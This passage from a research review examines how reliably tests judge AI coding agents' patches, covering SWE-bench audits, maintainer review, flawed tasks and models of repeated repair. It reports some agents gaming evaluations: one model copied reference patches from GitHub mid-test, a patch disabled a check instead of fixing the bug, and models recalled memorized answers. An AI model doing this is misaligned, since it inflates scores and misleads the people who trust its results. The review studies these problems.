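Half of the 22 wrong patches introduced regressions. One was for a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, which raised an error when creating a point on a plane in a certain mode because it misidentified the coordinates as imaginary. The reference patch corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch disabled the check in that mode, which removed the error but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates. GenProg had made a similar change to libtiff, but without a bug report.

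Six more were partial repairs. One was supposed to let a clustering function accept any fraction between 0 and 1 for one of its settings, but some fractions still caused an error. Three patches fixed the issue but also made an unrelated change, such as repeating a line so that a list contained duplicates. The last two had plain coding mistakes, including a reference to an undefined error type on a line that no test ran.

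Of the 77 agent patches that differed from the human ones, 36 made the same change in a different way, 21 changed some extra behaviour, and only four left out part of the human repair. Extra changes accounted for 8 of the 22 wrong patches.

Wang and colleagues estimated the overall rate by assuming that the sample was typical. Since 22 of the 77 sampled patches were wrong, about 74 of the 260 differing patches would be. Another 23 patches failed the developers' tests but were not flagged by PatchDiff, which brings the total to about 97 of 877, or 11 per cent. On this estimate, the agents' resolve rates were about six percentage points too high (6.2 in the paper's abstract, 6.4 in its text).

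The 11 per cent estimate rests on a sample of only 77 patches, so sampling error alone could put the true rate between about 8 and 14 per cent. The undecided cases could change the estimate more, because it counts none of them as wrong. If all of them were wrong, the rate would be about 31 per cent. Some of the 594 patches that neither check flagged may also be wrong, since PatchDiff can only find differences that show up in the tests its model generates.

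Stronger benchmark tests also suggest that some passing patches are wrong. UTBoost and *SWE-ABS* (2026) both add tests to SWE-bench. SWE-ABS rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20 per cent, though some of the rejected patches may be valid.

### Why other reviewers found more

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) gives a higher figure, based on a manual review of 251 patches that SWE-agent, running GPT-4, produced for the full SWE-bench and that passed every test. Three of the researchers independently compared each patch with the human-written one and settled disagreements by discussion. The paper also gives figures for two subsets, SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified.

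| Verdict | Full benchmark (251 patches) | Lite (54) | Verified (112) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 32 (12.8%) | 5 (9.3%) | 14 (12.5%) |
| Incomplete | 37 (14.7%) | 3 (5.6%) | 11 (9.8%) |
| Changed different files or functions | 9 (3.6%) | 0 | 0 |
| Solution given in the issue or its comments | 82 (32.7%) | 18 (33.3%) | 37 (33.0%) |

In the paper's best-known result, the agent's resolve rate falls from 12.47 to 3.97 per cent once all these patches are removed. Much of that fall is not due to wrong code. If the agent copies a solution from the issue text, the score is weak evidence of its ability, but the patch may still be good. The starting figure also includes 35 patches for which the logs did not confirm that every test had passed. Without the leaked solutions, the share that Aleithan and colleagues considered wrong is 31 per cent on the full benchmark and 22 per cent on Verified.

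That rate is still twice the 11 per cent that Wang and colleagues found on the same 500 tasks. One likely reason is that SWE-agent with GPT-4 was a weaker agent, solving 22 per cent of Verified against 53 to 62 per cent for the three later agents. Even with equally good tests, a larger share of a weaker agent's passing patches will be wrong.

The two studies also used different standards. Aleithan and colleagues counted a patch as incomplete if it left out cases that the human patch handled. Wang and colleagues called a patch wrong only if it broke the issue's stated requirements or introduced an error, and they put most doubtful patches in a separate group. Some of the patches that Aleithan and colleagues counted as incomplete would probably have gone into that group.

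Treating the human patch as the only right answer can also produce mistakes. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct were written differently from the developers' own. Some changed the code in a different place, so editing a different function is weak evidence of a fault. One of Aleithan and colleagues' examples looks doubtful. The task was to make a Django collection, which stores its items as dictionary keys, work in reverse order. They marked the agent's patch incorrect because it reversed only the keys, while the human patch reversed the dictionary. But in Python, reversing a dictionary gives its keys in reverse order, so the two patches as described return the same items.

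Experts can disagree about a single patch. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) describes a case in which three older tools produced the same patch for a charting library. One team of researchers called it correct, another called it wrong and a third could not decide. A panel of outside developers then judged it wrong. After Ye and colleagues discussed it with two of the teams by email, those teams agreed that it was correct. Ye and colleagues also generated tests from the human-written fixes and found ten wrong patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct.

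For reasons like these, Wu and colleagues declined to combine the error rates from the 33 studies and audits they compared. The rate depends on which patches are sampled and what counts as wrong. For the benchmark agents of 2024, a reasonable estimate is that between a tenth and a quarter of passing patches on Verified were wrong, with better evidence for the lower end.

### What maintainers would accept

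A patch can work and still be one that a project's maintainers would reject. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported a study in which maintainers reviewed agents' patches. It recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. Together the projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

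The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models: GPT-5 and four versions of Claude (3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, 4 Opus and 4.5 Sonnet). The main analysis uses only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. The per-model counts add up to 265, and the other 31 appear to be failed patches that METR used for a separate check. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written a patch. They either accepted it or asked for changes, and gave their main reason. METR could not run the projects' usual automatic checks on such old code, so it told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automatic grader. It also asked them not to object to missing tests.

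These were mixed with 47 of the original human-written patches, all of which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches. Some of the rejections were probably a matter of taste, since the maintainers rated about 85 per cent of the human patches as at least four fifths of the way to being ready. Disagreement on this scale is not unusual. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which five professional developers judged each of 189 patches and were unanimous on only 118.

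METR used the 68 per cent as a baseline, so a model whose patches maintainers accepted on 34 per cent of tasks would score 50. After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58 per cent of tasks and that maintainers accepted its patch on about 23 per cent, or 33 per cent after the adjustment. So maintainers turned down about six in ten passing patches, or about four in ten after adjusting for their strictness with human work. METR itself puts the share at "roughly half".

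The adjustment is rough. It treats every rejection of a human patch as noise that affects agents' patches in the same proportion, although a project's standards may have risen since the patch was merged. With only 47 patches, the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be from 55 to 81 per cent, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The gap also varied widely between projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, we can't tell whether pytest is a stricter project or had a stricter reviewer.

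Nor does a rejection always mean a false pass. The maintainers could choose among three main reasons:

- Core functionality: the patch does not solve the issue, or has bugs.
- Breaks other code: the patch damages something else in the project.
- Code quality: the code is long-winded, for instance, or ignores the project's conventions.

Only the first two make a patch incorrect. If a maintainer rejects working code because of its style, the tests still gave the correct result, because nobody designed them to judge style. METR, as quoted in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, describes functional errors as "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections. The mix of problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found functional errors in more of its passing patches. With Claude 4 Opus,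 the change was mostly that patches that had failed the tests now passed but were badly written. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models.

METR's figures therefore measure how many passing patches are ready to merge, and overstate how many are wrong. They are consistent with an error rate of 11 per cent or one well above it.

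METR does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human developer normally receives comments and revises the patch. One round of feedback or a better prompt might settle many of the complaints, especially those about style. The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is also more than a year old, and Joel Becker, a co-author of the study, expects rapid progress to close gaps of this size quickly, according to The Decoder. METR found that maintainers' acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. When it counted only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, which is too uncertain to support a forecast in either direction.

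METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the benchmark's tests. Its separate check supported this assumption, since the tests wrongly rejected a patch on only one of 27 issues. However, OpenAI's audit of Verified found more tests that reject correct patches.

### After a false pass

A false pass usually stops the agent while it still has the time and budget to find the mistake. Patch A would need only one more example, because an agent that saw it fail on 1,000,000 would almost certainly correct it.

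The patch then goes to a reviewer who knows that all tests passed. METR's maintainers knew this too and still found functional errors, so careful review does catch some incorrect patches that pass the tests. But they were experts on their own projects, and METR was paying them by the hour. A reviewer with 20 patches waiting may well read less closely after seeing that the tests passed.

The reviewer also cannot use PatchDiff, the researchers' best tool, because it compares the agent's patch with a human repair of the same fault, and a team that hands a fault to an agent has no such repair. The team's tests may also be weaker than a benchmark's, particularly if they are new. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 tasks in which a tool generated tests from the issue and a model wrote the patches. Of the patches that passed the generated tests, 22 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and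 33 per cent of GPT-4o's failed the benchmark's hidden tests.

If the reviewer misses the fault too, it reaches users, and the team probably closes the report. When a repair is incomplete, a user who runs into the remaining fault has to report it again, perhaps to a team that thinks the bug is fixed. A regression can take longer to trace because the complaint concerns a different feature from the one in the original report. For example, the shop might first learn of the fault in Patch B from a customer who received 25 boxes.

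Security faults can stay hidden longest, since the program may work normally for everyone except an attacker. Functional tests check that a program does what its users want, and seldom cover what an attacker would try. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines agents' patches that pass these tests but leave a vulnerability open or create a new one.

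## How often do tests reject a correct repair?

A patch can meet every requirement in the bug report and still fail because the tests check for something that isn't in the report. Unlike a flaky failure, this failure recurs on every run.

When a test rejects a correct repair, the test is usually either over-strict, accepting only one way of writing the repair, or over-broad, checking behaviour that nobody requested. Both problems are common in benchmarks because developers write the tests to confirm that their own repairs work, and have little reason to allow for other correct repairs.

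### A missing name and two missing issues

Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, comes with a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which state what type a value should have. The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by name. In the SWE-bench task made from this repair, pylint-4551, the agent receives only the user's complaint, which does not mention the function. If the agent reads the type hints correctly but gives its own function a different name, the test file stops with an import error before it checks any diagrams. SWE-bench tried to exclude tasks with this kind of error, and the reviewers of SWE-bench Verified looked for unfair tests, but neither removed this task.

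The task sympy-18199 has over-broad tests. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` finds numbers *x* for which *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. Zero is a solution when *p* divides *a*, but a user reported that the function left it out. The developer's pull request added the zero, but it also resolved two other issues and extended the function to non-prime *p*. The agent sees only one of the three issues but has to pass the tests for all of them. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

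Other tests require a particular output. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a Django task in which a date field crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the repaired code to return exactly "0-0-0", which the issue never mentions. An agent could reasonably return the date as the user typed it, as Django already does for other invalid dates, but that repair would fail the test.

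### How much of SWE-bench Verified is affected

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. It ran its o3 model 64 times and selected the 138 of the 500 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each selected task, and another team checked any flaw they reported.

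The reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 per cent). Of these, 49 had over-strict tests (35.5 per cent of the sample), 26 had over-broad tests (18.8 per cent) and seven had other problems (5.1 per cent).

The 59.4 per cent rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI sampled, which were ones that a strong model, o3, often failed. Unfair tests cause some failures, so this sample was bound to contain a disproportionate share of flawed tasks. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16 per cent. Some of them probably have flaws too, since o3 could pass an over-strict test by happening to choose the expected detail.

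Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, reviewed all 500 tasks by hand and found that the issue and the pull request did not match in 68 of them (13.6 per cent). Mismatches were most common in the tasks that agents found hardest. They affected 14 of the 34 tasks (41 per cent) that none of 131 agents had solved, compared with 5.7 per cent of those that more than 100 agents had solved. This is another reason not to apply OpenAI's rate to the whole benchmark. But a few of the mismatches make a task easier, for instance when the old code already contains part of the repair. The researchers also found only one task in which a test required an exact wording that was not stated.

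Aggarwal and Hu looked for over-strict and over-broad tests directly. They gave two language models each task's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct repair would pass. They counted a task as flawed only if both models answered no. On tasks already known to be flawed or sound, most of which were clear cases, this method caught 89 per cent of the flawed ones and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the sound ones. Across all of Verified, it flagged 117 tasks, or 23 per cent. The 30 best agents on the public leaderboard solved an average of 31 per cent of the flagged tasks and 88 per cent of the rest.

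That gap could just mean that the flagged tasks are harder, so Aggarwal and Hu also checked the agents' patches:

1. They had a model loosen the requirements that the task description left open.
2. They kept the looser tests only if these still failed on the original code and still accepted the reference patch and the agents' patches that had passed before.
3. They reran 2,186 patches that had failed the original fail-to-pass tests but broken nothing else.

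Of these patches, 61 per cent now passed. Looser tests will also let some bad patches through, so the researchers repeated the exercise on tasks that neither model had flagged, forcing the loosening model to remove a requirement. This time, 29 per cent of the failed patches passed, mostly on five tasks. In four of the five, the patches the researchers inspected handled the reported case but missed a related one.

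If all the newly passing patches were correct, each of the 30 agents would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or about 7 to 12 percentage points. The average agent failed about 127 tasks and the median gain would be 45, so perhaps as many as a third of these agents' failures were correct repairs. False passes raise scores, by an estimated six points for the three agents that Wang, Pradel and Liu studied, so the two kinds of error may partly cancel out.

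METR's maintainers found a false failure on only one of 27 issues, but the sample is small, and they would have rejected some working code for its style.

### The audits of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, after the best score on its 731 public tasks had gone from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automatic filter read the task descriptions, the tests and the models' attempts, and picked out 286 suspicious tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. Agents with access to each project investigated the tasks several times, and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and together identified 249 (34.1 per cent). OpenAI sorted the problems into four categories:

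- Overly strict tests enforce details of the code that the description does not give.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests check and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- Misleading prompts point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. In one task, the description called for a single space and the test expected two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.
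- Low-coverage tests check too little, so incomplete work passes.

Low-coverage tests cause false passes, and they account for most of the difference between the two counts. The engineers judged them the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1 per cent. Without them, the two counts are close, at about 25 and 23 per cent.

OpenAI summarised the result as about 30 per cent broken and withdrew its recommendation of Pro. It did not publish its verdict on each task (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*), so outsiders cannot check the count. OpenAI also had some reason to dislike the benchmark. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on Pro and between 64 and 84 on other tests in an index run by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis.

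However, an outside start-up, Datacurve, had already found much the same problem in May, when it checked 30 random Pro tasks using three attempts from each of ten model configurations. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported that the tests rejected correct work in 24 per cent of verdicts and accepted wrong work in 8.5 per cent. These figures add up to the overall error rate of about 32 per cent, so they must be shares of all attempts. The share of correct patches that failed was therefore higher than 24 per cent. But a language model judged whether the patches were correct, and Datacurve was launching a rival benchmark.

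A public audit by a researcher named Kim took a stricter approach. *One to More, More to One* (2026) used it to decide which Pro tasks to exclude from an analysis. The exclusions were 83 tasks with mechanical evidence of an unclear or undetermined requirement, 26 that models from two families flagged as underspecified, and three whose reference patch failed the grading program.

The benchmark's makers responded in October with *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and dropped 89. Those 480 tasks are 66 per cent of the benchmark, but about half of them had faults in the grading program or the environment, and many needed only a change to which tests the program ran. The main problem in 141 tasks was a requirement missing from the description, and in 15 the description contradicted the tests.

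| Review of Pro | What it counted | Tasks | Share of 731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | Any of the four problems | 200 | 27% |
| OpenAI, engineers | Any of the four problems | 249 | 34% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Tests that go beyond the description | 258 | 35% |
| Kim, as used in *One to More, More to One* | Unclear requirements or a failing reference patch | 112 | 15% |
| Dan and colleagues | Unstated or contradicted requirements | 156 | 21% |

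Aggarwal and Hu had no set of Pro tasks known to be sound, so their false-alarm rate on Pro is unknown and their figure may be too high. Kim required firmer evidence, so Kim's figure is probably too low. It seems likely that at least a fifth of the original Pro tasks have tests that could reject a correct patch. The share of correct patches rejected may be lower, because an agent may happen to write one that the tests accept.

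Dan and colleagues mostly left the tests unchanged and added the missing requirement to the description. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch then wrote a solution from the new text, and the team kept the change only if that solution passed. In one task, the agent had to list the applications on a Mac. Agents following the description used the folder name when they couldn't read an application's name, so they reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". No agent had solved the task before the engineers added the missing detail, and all five they tried afterwards did.

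Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4 per cent of tasks on the revised benchmark. The gains on repaired tasks are good evidence that many earlier failures were caused by flaws in the benchmark, although removing 89 tasks also raised the overall score.

### When the model has seen the answer

Models may also have been trained on the answers, a problem called contamination. The human repairs have been on GitHub for years, along with release notes and discussions, and AI companies train models on such pages.

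Remembering a repair helps a model on a fair task only if the model could not have solved the task anyway. When a test is over-strict, memory can also give two equally capable models different scores. Suppose both models can repair all 100 faults in a benchmark, but 20 of the tests require a name that the description does not give. A model that has never seen the repairs and guesses none of the names scores 80, while one that remembers 15 of the names scores 95.

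OpenAI found signs of this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, django-14725, require an `edit_only` parameter that the task description does not explicitly specify. In its recorded reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter with this name around version 4.1.

One such record does not explain all 31 successes. A model may also guess the detail or infer it from the surrounding code, as Aggarwal and Hu note. They found four tasks whose tests accept only one arbitrary choice, such as a particular list order, yet nearly all the top agents pass these tests. Agents may share the habits of the developers who wrote the tests.

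OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each Verified task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the reference patch or exact wording from some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could recite the description and the repair, including the line numbers, from the task's identification number alone. This shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but the test did not measure how much that raised their scores.

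In February, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases in Pro, and no model could recite a complete reference patch. But Ganhotra observes that by April, OpenAI was attaching a note about "evidence of memorization" to GPT-5.5's Pro score.

Agents can also look up the answer during the test. Dan and colleagues found one model copying reference patches from GitHub on 351 tasks that it had solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. Their revised benchmark blocks internet access and removes the repairs from the project history, but it cannot remove what a model learned in training, so some of the 99.4 per cent may still come from recall.

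### Over-strict tests in a team's own code

An agent that can read an over-strict test may change its patch to fit. The change may be harmless, as with the pylint tests, where the agent would see the import and name its function `get_annotation`. If it could read the SymPy tests, it would probably also extend the function to non-prime values, which nobody had asked for, and the reviewer would have a larger patch and more mathematics to check. In the task with the two spaces, it might add the second space, and the patch would pass with the wrong output.

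An agent often can't tell from the test alone which details matter. A test may compare an error message word for word because another program searches the logs for those exact words, or only because the developer pasted in the program's output when writing the test. An agent working for a team can ask a colleague, who may know the reason, but an agent in a benchmark run has nobody to ask.

Old tests can cause the same problem even though they pass before the repair. Suppose a customer complains that an error message is confusing and the agent rewrites it. A test elsewhere in the project still checks for the original wording, so it now fails. If the agent relies on that test, it will restore the confusing message.

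Sometimes the agent cannot see the test, for example when a private check reports only that the patch failed. It must then find the hidden requirement by trial and error, and may rewrite a correct patch several times, risking a new fault each time. An agent may also be slow to give up. In experiments by Dan and colleagues, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the median successful run by the same model with the same tools. Harder tasks probably explain part of that difference, and those agents did not see the hidden tests' verdicts as they worked. An agent that kept seeing a correct patch fail would have even more reason to continue.

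## What happens when an agent keeps repairing on an unreliable signal?

An agent that keeps editing after a test failure may fix an incorrect patch or break a correct one. Which happens more often depends on the tests' error rates and the quality of the agent's edits.

### How far to trust one pass

Even with the same tests, a pass from a weaker agent is worth less. To see by how much, let *p* be the share of an agent's patches that are right before any check (its base rate), *s* the share of right patches that pass the tests, and *a* the share of wrong patches that pass. Right patches that pass make up *ps* of the total, and wrong patches that pass make up (1 − *p*)*a*. The share of accepted patches that are right is therefore

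*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*a*).

Suppose an agent gets 60 per cent of its patches right, and the tests pass 95 per cent of right patches and 20 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 100 patches, 57 right ones and 8 wrong ones pass, so about 88 per cent of the accepted patches are right. If a weaker agent gets only 20 per cent of its patches right and uses the same tests, 19 right patches and 16 wrong ones pass, and the share drops to about 54 per cent.

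For the weaker agent, halving the false-pass rate to 10 per cent would raise that share from 54 to 70 per cent, while eliminating every false failure would raise it only to 56 per cent.

A false-pass rate of 20 per cent is plausible. Wang, Pradel and Liu's estimate for SWE-bench Verified implies a rate of about 14 per cent if the tests passed 95 per cent of the correct patches.

The rate at which tests accept wrong code also depends on which model wrote it. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, checking answers with the original tests and using a much larger suite to determine which were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5 per cent of the wrong answers from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 per cent of those from GPT-4o. A stronger model's passing answers can still be correct more often, but a team that changes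 models can't assume its tests' error rates will stay the same.

### A model of repeated repair

Suppose a loop runs for a fixed number of rounds. In each round it runs the tests, keeps the code if they pass, and has the agent edit the code if they fail. Let *v* be the validity, the share of tasks on which the current code is correct, and let *b* be the false-failure rate, 1 − *s*. An edit repairs wrong code with probability *r* and breaks correct code with probability *d*.

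Validity rises when wrong code fails the tests and the edit repairs it, which happens on (1 − *v*)(1 − *a*)*r* of the tasks. It falls when right code fails the tests and the edit damages it, which happens on *vbd* of them. The change per round is

(1 − *v*)(1 − *a*)*r* − *vbd*.

As validity rises, less wrong code remains to repair and more right code is at risk. Gains and losses balance when validity reaches

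(1 − *a*)*r* / ((1 − *a*)*r* + *bd*).

The table shows validity at two false-failure rates for an agent whose first patch is right on 70 per cent of tasks, with *a* = 0.2, *r* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.5.

| False-failure rate | Start | 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 64% | 60% | 54% | 52% | 52% |
| 5% | 70% | 73% | 76% | 81% | 84% | 86% |

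The same agent steadily improves or worsens depending on which of the two sets of tests it uses. For this agent, the first round leaves validity unchanged at a false-failure rate of about 14 per cent. With a large, slightly flaky suite that rejects correct code 63 per cent of the time, validity would fall towards 34 per cent.

False passes matter less in this loop than in a single check, because they only leave wrong code unchanged, while a false failure leads the agent to edit correct code and perhaps break it. Removing all false passes would raise the long-run figure in the top row only from 52 to 57 per cent.

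A good first patch offers no lasting protection either. If its edits had the same repair and damage rates, an agent that started at 90 per cent would drift down to 86 per cent even with the better tests. A stronger agent would probably do less damage, though, and settle at a higher level.

These figures are a simplified illustration, and they rest on several assumptions:

- The tests' errors are independent from round to round. Over-strict tests break this assumption. Suppose 30 per cent of tasks have tests that always reject right code and the rest have no false failures. The average false-failure rate is still 30 per cent, but long-run validity is 77 per cent instead of 52. Nearly all the harm falls on the affected tasks, where validity settles at 24 per cent.
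- The chances of repair and damage are the same on every task and in every round, whatever the agent has already tried.
- The agent edits after every failure and never recognises a false alarm.
- The loop tests code again after it has passed.

The last assumption makes a large difference. If the agent instead stops permanently the first time its code passes, and has as many rounds as it needs to get there, it ends with correct code on 74 per cent of tasks at the 30 per cent false-failure rate, slightly better than where it started. At the 5 per cent rate it ends at 82 per cent, slightly worse than if it had kept checking, because it never returns to a wrong patch that passed. The repeated-check model fits a nightly job that reruns the suite and sends an agent to fix whatever fails, while the stopping model is closer to a single repair session.

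### What agents do in practice

Real agents often fall between these two cases. *Termination Lag* (2026) measured when coding agents first had a correct patch and when they stopped. In successful runs, the median share of steps taken after the first correct patch ranged from 35 to 60 per cent across the main settings. Agents spent most of these steps checking and exploring, but some later edits broke the repair.

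Stopping once the tests pass can help some agents and hurt others. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) estimated the effect of stopping agents after the repository's tests had passed twice. SWE-agent would have solved 2.8 percentage points fewer tasks, and a smaller version of it 0.3 points fewer, because their later edits repaired slightly more patches than they broke. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later edits broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping after the second pass would have gained 0.9 points, and stopping after the first would have gained 1.7.

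Damage can easily outweigh repair when a model has no test results. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, had two small models repeatedly search short C++ programs for bugs and fix them, with no memory of earlier rounds. In one setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started from correct programs and made one small edit at a time. On average, a round broke 29 per cent of the programs that were correct and repaired 6 per cent of those that were wrong. In many runs, the model ended up repeatedly making and undoing the same change. These rates are weak evidence about current agents that have a bug report and tests, but they show that the damage rate *d* can be several times larger than the repair rate *r*.

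Even with accurate test results, an agent that has to keep editing can break code that was already correct. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) made a small model revise its repairs of 30 Python functions three times. With up-to-date test results, 82 per cent of the programs were right after one revision but only 67 per cent after two. Meanwhile, the share that had been right at some point rose to 85 per cent. The model was breaking programs it had already got right, so a loop that kept earlier versions could have gone back to them.

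More rounds help most when everything starts out broken. *EvidenT* (2026) describes an agent that repairs software packages that fail to build. With GPT-5-mini, raising the agent's limit from one round to three increased its success rate from 29 to 54 per cent. The agent had no correct code to damage at the start, and a failed build is usually a real failure. Gains shrink as the rounds continue, and *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) found that most of them come in the first three or four steps. Similarly, in the simple model with the better tests, half of the possible gain arrives by the fourth round.

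### Whether noise also spoils the edits

So far, false failures have done harm only by causing needless edits. They might also distract the agent from the failures that matter and make its necessary edits worse, which would lower *r*.

*SpecForge* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof of something close to this. Its system writes a description of each function in a program, generates new code from the descriptions alone and uses the failing tests to improve the descriptions. The paper divides these failures into informative and noisy ones, and its theorem states that adding noisy failures to a batch of informative ones always lowers the chance of a successful revision.

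However, the proof assumes its conclusion. It assumes that the chance of success rises with the information in the batch and falls with the noise, and that a batch with noise has a strictly lower chance of success than the same batch without it. The theorem then follows in a line or two. The theorem can't settle whether a language model does worse after reading a noisy failure or ignores it, and it doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

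Cheng and colleagues also mean something different by noise. Their system, SpecForge, generates tests from working code and keeps only those that the code passes, so few of the failures should be random. The noisy failures are mostly redundant, uninformative or caused by a fault in another function. SpecForge deals with them by drawing several subsets of the failures and trying a revision based on each. This may well help, since SpecForge beat its strongest rival by an average of 5.7 percentage points, but that figure measures the whole system rather than this step alone.

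### A rule for when to stop

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, turn the same four rates into a stopping rule, VRR-Stop. A verifier, in most of their experiments a language model, judges the current answer eight times. VRR-Stop uses Bayes' rule to convert the votes, the verifier's two error rates and what it already knew into a probability *q* that the answer is right. One more edit would change the expected validity by

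(1 − *q*)*r* − *qd*.

This is positive only if *q* is below *r* / (*r* + *d*), so VRR-Stop stops editing once *q* reaches that threshold. The verifier's error rates affect *q* but not the threshold.

With *r* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.5, as in the table, the threshold is about 29 per cent. Suppose the agent that starts at 70 per cent sees its patch fail one check. If the false-failure rate is 5 per cent, the chance that the patch is right drops to 13 per cent and the agent should edit. If the rate is 30 per cent, that chance is still 47 per cent and the agent should leave the patch alone. A second, independent failure would reduce it to 25 per cent and justify an edit. When tests are unreliable, the agent should therefore rerun the check before it edits the code. Rerunning helps only with random failures, not with over-strict tests.

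VRR-Stop needs estimates of all four rates. It infers the verifier's error rates from the pattern of repeated votes, and estimates the repair and damage rates from up to 300 labelled examples of answers before and after an edit.

In the paper's main experiment, a stress test on school mathematics problems rather than code repair, VRR-Stop ended with 72.2 per cent of answers right, compared with 11.6 per cent for a loop that always made five edits. Wu, Shen and colleagues gave the model that made the edits an altered copy of each problem, for example with "every 10 minutes" changed to "every 17 minutes", while the verifier saw the original. As a result, the first edit made 79 per cent of the right answers wrong and corrected only 32 per cent of the wrong ones.

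The five-edit loop is also a weak baseline, because it edits even when the verifier accepts the answer. Making no edits scored 70.0 per cent, and the difference from VRR-Stop could be due to chance. Stopping once most of the votes were favourable scored 69.0 per cent. So most of the 60.6-point gain came from avoiding harmful edits, and a much simpler rule would have achieved nearly all of it. When the editing model received the correct problem, five edits scored 87.5 per cent and VRR-Stop 84.5 per cent. In that setting, the share of wrong answers that an edit repaired fell from 42 per cent in the first round to 3 per cent in the fifth, so the assumption of constant rates is only approximate.

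VRR-Stop can fail badly when the verifier barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Wu, Shen and colleagues measure how well it does so as 1 − *a* − *b*, where *a* and *b* are the verifier's two error rates. The result is zero when the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and it was only 0.03 with Llama-3-8B as both solver and verifier. VRR-Stop's estimates of the error rates were wrong in that test, and it scored 22.3 per cent, compared with 80.3 per cent for making no edits. The proposed fallback, VRR-Guard, scored 79.3 per cent. It doesn't estimate the error rates, and it keeps the best answer so far unless a new one receives at least five more of the eight votes.

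Applying this to code repair would take extra work. A test suite without flaky tests gives the same verdict on all eight runs, so a team couldn't estimate its error rates by repeating it. The team would need patches that people had already judged right or wrong. The paper includes a small trial on short Python exercises, where VRR-Stop did as well as the same rule given the true error rates. But those exercises involve no large codebase, and the verifier was again a language model.

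### Discarding patches instead of editing them

An agent can avoid damaging correct code by resampling. Instead of editing a rejected patch, it writes a new one each time and submits the first that passes. Resampling also has a limit.

Take the weaker agent from the first example, with a base rate of 20 per cent and tests that pass 95 per cent of right patches and 20 per cent of wrong ones. Each patch has a 35 per cent chance of passing. After *N* independent tries, the chance of having submitted a right patch is

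0.54 × (1 − 0.65^*N*).

The chance of ending with a correct patch is 19 per cent after one try and 48 per cent after five. More tries cannot raise it above 54 per cent, the share of accepted patches that are correct. An agent whose patches are correct 60 per cent of the time would do better by submitting its first attempt without testing it.

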